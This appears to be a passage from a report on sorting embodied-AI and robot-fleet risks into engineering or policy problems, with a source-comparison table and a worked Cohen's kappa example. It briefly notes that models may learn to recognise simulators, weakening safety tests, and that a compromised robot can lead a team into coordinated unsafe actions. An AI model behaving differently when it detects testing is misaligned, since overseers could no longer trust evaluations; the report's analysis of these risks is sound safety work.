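If failures are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of daily injuries is about 3. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 100, so even a slight tendency to fail together makes very bad days far more likely. Hospitals and insurers can cope with ten injuries a day much more easily than with thousands at once.

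A sort misses failures that affect many robots at once if an entry gives a failure rate but doesn't record how many robots share the same model or source of updates. PAISI warns that one compromised model or update channel can affect many machines. Robots can also pass problems to each other. Gong and colleagues cite a study in which attackers who took over one robot in a team could lead the others into coordinated unsafe actions.

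Engineers can limit the spread of shared faults by releasing updates in stages. If an update goes first to 1 percent of a fleet of 100,000 robots and someone notices a fault in time, the fault reaches only 1,000 of them. But a fault that appears only in rare conditions could easily pass this trial. Regulators would then need the power to take a fleet out of service. That may be slow because, as Alt and colleagues point out, shutting robots down could require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent connection would make remote shutdown easier but create security and privacy risks.

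### Published classifications side by side

The table below compares four sources on PAISI's eight risks. Only PAISI sorts these exact risks, so the placements in the other columns are inferences from the measures each source recommends. "None given" means the source has no separate placement for that risk.

| Risk | PAISI | Ma and colleagues | Perlo and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
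| Harmful goals from misuse | Engineering, with policy | Engineering | Both | Both |
| Harmful goals from misalignment | Engineering, with policy | None given | Counted under accidents | Engineering |
| Accidental physical harm | Engineering, with policy | Both | Both | None given |
| Emotional dependency | Engineering, with policy | Policy | Mainly policy | None given |
| Loss of privacy | Engineering, with policy | None given | Both | Both |
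| Inequality and job loss | Mainly policy | Policy | Mainly policy | None given |
| Malicious development | Mainly policy | None given | None given | None given |
| Power centralization | Mainly policy | None given | Mainly policy | None given |

Li and colleagues have no column because they organise attacks and defences by the part of the robot involved and do not assign risks to engineering or policy.

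The sources disagree most clearly about emotional dependency. They also differ in coverage, since only PAISI classifies malicious development. Where they agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because PAISI's list draws on Perlo and colleagues' list.

### A check by two sorters

A better way to test the sort is to have two people each do it, without discussing their answers until both have finished. They should work from the same written descriptions and evidence, because otherwise they may be sorting different risks. It helps if one is an engineer and the other knows the law, since two engineers could share a blind spot.

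Suppose they sort 40 entries with the results below. The data are invented.

| | Second sorter: engineering | Second sorter: policy | Second sorter: both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First sorter: engineering** | 12 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| **First sorter: policy** | 1 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| **First sorter: both** | 3 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| **Total** | 16 | 10 | 14 | 40 |

They agree on 12 + 8 + 8 = 28 entries, or 70 percent. But they would have agreed on some entries even if each had assigned the same totals at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

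$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement, 0.70, and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. To find *p_e*, multiply the two sorters' totals for each category, add the results and divide by 40²:

$$p_e = \frac{16 \times 16 + 12 \times 10 + 12 \times 14}{1600} = 0.34$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.34}{1 - 0.34} \approx 0.55$$

The sorters' kappa is a little over halfway between 0, which means agreement no better than chance, and 1, which means complete agreement.

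The correction matters most when one category dominates. If both sorters assigned 38 of the 40 entries to engineering but each assigned a different two to policy, they would agree on 90 percent of the entries. Their kappa would be about −0.05, because they never agreed that a risk needed policy.

The disagreements are more useful than the score. In the table, 10 of the 12 disagreements involve the "both" category, so the sorters mostly agree on the main response but differ on whether a second is necessary. A clearer rule for when to choose "both" would probably resolve many of these disagreements. If the sorters had split between engineering and policy, the descriptions would need more work.

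Even with forty entries, the rough 95 percent range for this kappa is wide, from 0.33 to 0.76. With only PAISI's eight risks, it would be too wide to be much use. A high kappa also doesn't show that the placements are right, since both sorters may have believed the same weak study.

### When to sort again

Each entry should list the developments that would change its placement, so that whoever reviews it knows what to look for. These seem the most important:

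- **Simulation tests reliably predict how real robots behave.** Inspectors could then check a robot's decisions cheaply and often, and a law could require a passing score. Gong and colleagues find that most current evaluations use simulations, standard datasets or a few types of robot. The predictions would also have to hold for models that can tell they are in a simulator, which Alt and colleagues expect advanced models to learn.
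- **Safety training holds up outside the lab**, in unfamiliar situations and against determined attackers. Separate guardrails would then matter less.
- **Regulators accept a method for certifying learned controllers.** Policy on decision safety could then rely less on lawsuits after an injury.
- **Models can judge purpose and consent from what they perceive**, for example by telling chest compressions from an assault without anyone declaring a purpose. More of the harm from malicious owners would then be an engineering problem.
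- **Robots stop producing plans that people can read.** Some newer designs plan with world models, which predict how a scene will change, and may do so entirely in numbers. A guardrail that checks written plans would have nothing to check. Gong and colleagues left world models out of their main review because researchers have barely studied the security of robots that use them.
- **Insurers gather enough claims to price robot accidents.** Premiums could then reward safer designs even without a new law.
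- **A robot starts learning after it is sold, or its fleet grows tenfold.** Continued learning can make an earlier test out of date, and a larger fleet turns the same shared fault into a larger accident.
- **A legal deadline moves or a court interprets a duty.** The EU has already postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties once, so an entry that relies on a future law should include the date when it takes effect.
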